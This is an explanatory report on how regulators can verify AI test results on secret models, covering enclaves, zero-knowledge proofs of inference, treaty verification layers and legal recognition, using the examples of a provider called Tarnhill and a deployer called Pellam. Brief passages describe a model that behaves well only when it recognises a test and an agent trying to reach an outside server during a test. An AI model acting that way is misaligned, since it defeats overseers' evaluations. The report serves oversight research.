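In both techniques, Tarnhill is the prover, which makes a claim, and the AI Office is the verifier, which checks it. Tarnhill's weights may fill a terabyte, but their cryptographic hash has perhaps 64 characters and still changes if a single weight does. To make a commitment, Tarnhill publishes a value calculated from its weights before the test, so it can't claim afterwards that it meant a different model. If Tarnhill includes a secret random number in the calculation, the value reveals nothing about the weights. Tarnhill signs a file with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the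 signature with the matching public key.

If Tarnhill signs a statement that "the model with this hash refused 99% of the requests", the AI Office knows who made the claim and which model it is about, but still has to trust Tarnhill that this model produced the score.

### A test inside a protected computer

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware also encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to connect a score to a secret model.

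First, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and on the code that runs and scores them. The enclave starts from published software that anyone can inspect and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs this hash, called the measurement, together with the key. Tarnhill and the auditor compare the measurement with the hash of the published software and check the signature with the hardware vendor's public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, they know that only this enclave can decrypt what they encrypt with the new key.

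Tarnhill then uploads its encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything and runs the test in a closed-off area, so that malicious code from either side can't tamper with the measurements. Only one overall result leaves the enclave. The chip signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log. An authority in Seoul that had no part in the test can check the signature.

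The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run models on CPUs rather than GPUs. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight so it would fit in memory. The team ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summaries and toxic replies (ToxicChat).

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
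|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Loading the model took at most two minutes. A reply of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would take almost two minutes, compared with a second on the GPU. Most of the delay comes from the ordinary processor, since the enclave itself cut the speed by only about 10%. The enclave also doubled the price, because the host needs a larger machine. At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion give a factor of 21.7, but that figure is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as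 five times.

An enclave can certify that the compressed model came from Tarnhill's full model, but that doesn't prove that the two behave alike. The prototype's lower MMLU score suggests that they may not, although the enclave version also had less room for text, which could have lowered the score.

### Singapore's test of a Gemini model

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), GPU support has since made enclaves practical for AI, and NVIDIA's platform is the most mature. In August 2026 Google announced what it calls the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts.

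OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the non-profit's software managed the exchange between the parties in an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, tested the model first, using unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's safety institute then tested it with its own prompts. Anthropic and the UK's safety institute had tried the same software in 2024, but only with GPT-2 and public test data, so neither had anything confidential to protect.

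The pilot is the closest any safety institute has come to running a secret test on a secret model abroad. However, Google supplied the model, the cloud and the enclave service, so Singapore's protection against Google depended partly on Google's own product. A cloud company with no stake in the result would be a more convincing host.

Enclaves can also record what an agent does. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a test environment that signs a record of every action and whether it complied with the rules. Several regulators can check the same record without seeing the model's weights. If Tarnhill's agent tried to contact an outside server during a test, regulators in Brussels and Singapore would both see the attempt from a single test.

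### Connecting the test to the model in use

Tarnhill could have one model tested and sell another. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider can save money by switching to a smaller model when demand is high, compressing the weights further or cutting off part of a long input. Customers would often not notice these changes from the text alone. Attacking the model with difficult prompts also cannot show that the provider is serving the expected version (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026).

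For this purpose, Attestable Audits adds a second enclave. When Pellam uses Tarnhill's model, this enclave hashes the weights before starting and stops if they differ from the tested ones. Each reply then comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the reply and the model's test result. Pellam could keep these statements and show a regulator years later which model rejected a particular applicant.

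This works only if the provider runs its everyday service in enclaves. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, two large model-rental services, do not offer this to customers, even though both companies sell enclaves. For now, Pellam could probably show that somebody had tested a model with a certain hash, but not that its own requests went to that model.

A public log would also make it harder for Tarnhill to run a test ten times and publish only the best result, provided the log records the start of each run as well as its score.

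### How a zero-knowledge proof would work for Pellam

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose an authority in Singapore wants to run its own bias test on Pellam's screener with 20,000 invented applications, half from men and half from women. The decisions come from Tarnhill's secret model, so Tarnhill has to produce the proofs. In this simplified example, the model reads one application and the job description and answers with one word, "forward" or "reject".

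Tarnhill first publishes a commitment C to its weights W. For each application x, it returns the decision y and a proof of this statement:

*There are weights W that match the commitment C, and the model with these weights answers x with y.*

Singapore knows C, the applications and the decisions, but not the weights or any intermediate calculations. It can calculate selection rates from the decisions, and true-positive rates too if recruiters judge which applicants are qualified.

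To build the proof, Tarnhill writes out the model's run, including every intermediate result, as a very long list of numbers and commits to the list. It then answers challenges that combine all the steps algebraically at random points, so a single wrong step will almost certainly make the answer fail. Both sides calculate the challenges from a hash of what Tarnhill has already committed to, so Tarnhill can't choose easy ones and Singapore doesn't have to be online. For one recent system, the calculated chance that a false proof passes is about 1 in 10³¹ per attempt.

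Like a signed record, the proof does not show whether the test was good. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also produce valid proofs.

### Proving times in late 2026

Proofs for language models were very slow until recently. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, a system from 2024, took more than six minutes to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Three systems from October and November 2026 are much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives figures for a range of model sizes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system from the company MoonMath.ai and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced on 2 November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

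| System | Largest model proved | Length of text | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024), as measured in 2026 | 7 billion parameters | One run | 388 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each in batches of 24 | Yes |

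The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things. zkLLMPoT also takes about half an hour to commit to its largest model, and its proving time includes only the operations that the proof covers.

At FlashProve's speed, Singapore's test would take about 51 hours on one H100 GPU if each application and job description fit into 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The proofs would fill about 376 gigabytes. That is affordable for an occasional audit, but it would be expensive for every reply Tarnhill sells, because proving takes 70 to 95 times as long as running the model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

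Sable can handle longer applications. If each one filled 4,096 tokens, the test would take three weeks on one GPU and cost about $1,280. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, the number this test needs. The system as built is therefore meant for open models.

FlashProve normally proves only one token of a reply. That is enough for a one-word hiring decision, but not for a long answer about nerve agents, where the harmful part may come late. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser criterion. Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices made in generating it.

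Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because the usual calculations can give slightly different results on different hardware. The most likely next token in FlashProve's version differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's largest model, the figure was 13.7%. These figures are for general text, and hiring decisions may be more stable. On two standard benchmarks, Sable's versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals. If Tarnhill sells the original but proves the whole-number version, Singapore has tested a slightly different screener from the one being sold. Tarnhill could avoid this by selling the version it can prove, but the product would lose some accuracy.

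Song wants proofs to cover the model exactly as the provider runs it. The provider would record the computation and prove randomly chosen parts of it, allowing for rounding. By default, a provider could get almost half of the computation wrong in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 6.6 times as many samples, and the work of proving rises roughly in proportion. Proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, so the method is not yet an option for frontier models.

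### Six layers of verification between states

An enclave or a proof can support a claim about a model that Tarnhill has declared, but it can't reveal a second model that Tarnhill trained elsewhere and didn't declare. This limitation matters less for a company, which has customers, employees and regulators around it, than for a state that wants to evade a treaty.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check each other's compliance with such agreements. Suppose two states agree that nobody may release a frontier model widely until it has passed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. Each state would have to show that it produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims, and that these models passed the test. It would also have to show that its known data centres did no undeclared work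 and that it has no hidden data centres. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not affect Pellam.

The states have to account for all computing on this scale. Otherwise, a state could submit valid proofs for one model and train a forbidden one on any suitable chips in another building. If a data centre declares one training run, for example, and inspectors calculate that the run used only 60% of the electricity its chips consumed, the state has to explain the other 40%.

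Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
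| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and a trusted computer repeats parts of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between staff accounts | Depends on how well staff can lie |
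| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own information | Hard for third parties to check |

They describe whistleblower programmes as ready to implement, and interviews and intelligence work also have precedents. The three technical layers could probably be evaded until research makes substantial progress. Little had changed by December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview whose author claims no special expertise. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be switched back on.

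Baker and colleagues also distinguish compliance from safety. A state can prove that a model scored below the agreed limit, but somebody still has to show that models below the limit are safe enough.

### Trust in the chip maker

An enclave's signature depends on a chain of keys that leads back to the manufacturer, so in the Attestable Audits prototype everyone has to trust Amazon. A British regulator might accept that, but a Chinese one would have to believe that Amazon has kept its signing keys safe and built no backdoor into the enclave, even if the US government asked for one. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip.

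Even when the manufacturer is honest, enclaves can have flaws. Researchers have repeatedly found them, including some that let attackers learn secrets or interfere with the protected software. Because the signed measurement identifies the software, a verifier can reject versions with known flaws. Flaws in the chip itself are harder to deal with because new hardware takes a long time to arrive. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes this problem for verification hardware in general. Discovering a serious flaw also casts doubt on results the chip has already signed.

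Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each country can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result more credible, but it also puts Tarnhill's weights at greater risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them. Tarnhill would probably refuse to load its newest model into an enclave from a country it suspects of wanting to steal the model.

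Rival states might prefer hardware that both have inspected. Baker and colleagues say that methods for comparing a scanned chip with its published design still need research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more development before governments can rely on them to check compliance with regulations or treaties.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because their security does not depend on who made the chip. A verifier in Beijing can check a proof with software it has written itself. Trust in software still matters, mostly to Tarnhill, because a bug in the program that produces the proofs could leak its weights. FlashProve's developers have proved by computer that their protocol is sound and hides the weights, but have only tested the programs that implement it. An authority that receives a proof also has to establish by non-mathematical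 means that the commitment belongs to the model Tarnhill sells.

### Rules that could accept such evidence

Schnabl and colleagues write that future AI legislation might endorse methods like theirs. Until then, a signed result from an enclave is ordinary evidence. Pellam could include one in its technical documentation under the AI Act, which doesn't prescribe a method for bias tests. The Act requires test reports signed by the people responsible, so Pellam would need their signatures as well as the chip's.

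Enclaves might be most useful in Europe for bias tests on applicants' real ethnic origin, since the amended Act bars other parties from accessing those records. The Californian laboratory's code could process the records inside an enclave and release only the counts, so the laboratory would never see the records themselves. Lawyers would still have to decide whether this amounts to access.

Tarnhill could use an enclave for the outside evaluation that the EU Code requires. Test software running next to the weights could in principle also read the model's internal activations, which evaluators rarely see. The AI Office would have to decide whether this counts as the "appropriate" access required by the Code.

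A presumption of conformity would require a harmonised standard that names the method, or a common specification from the Commission. Most of the AI Act standards are unfinished, so their drafters could still include the method. They would have to say which enclaves and proof systems count, who approves the test code, and what happens to earlier results when somebody finds a flaw. They have little common practice to build on. According to *Cove*, a paper on audits between parties that distrust each other, existing schemes each use their own protocol and must re-establish the chain of trust for every new configuration. Formats such as OSCAL could carry the signed result once the drafters have settled these questions.

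Recognition abroad could start with the hardware. Common Criteria laboratories already test security chips, and member countries accept many of the certificates. If an enclave were certified, a regulator in Tokyo would have a reason beyond the manufacturer's word to trust the enclave's signatures. Japanese law would still have to say that a test run in such an enclave, using code the regulator has approved, satisfies a particular requirement.
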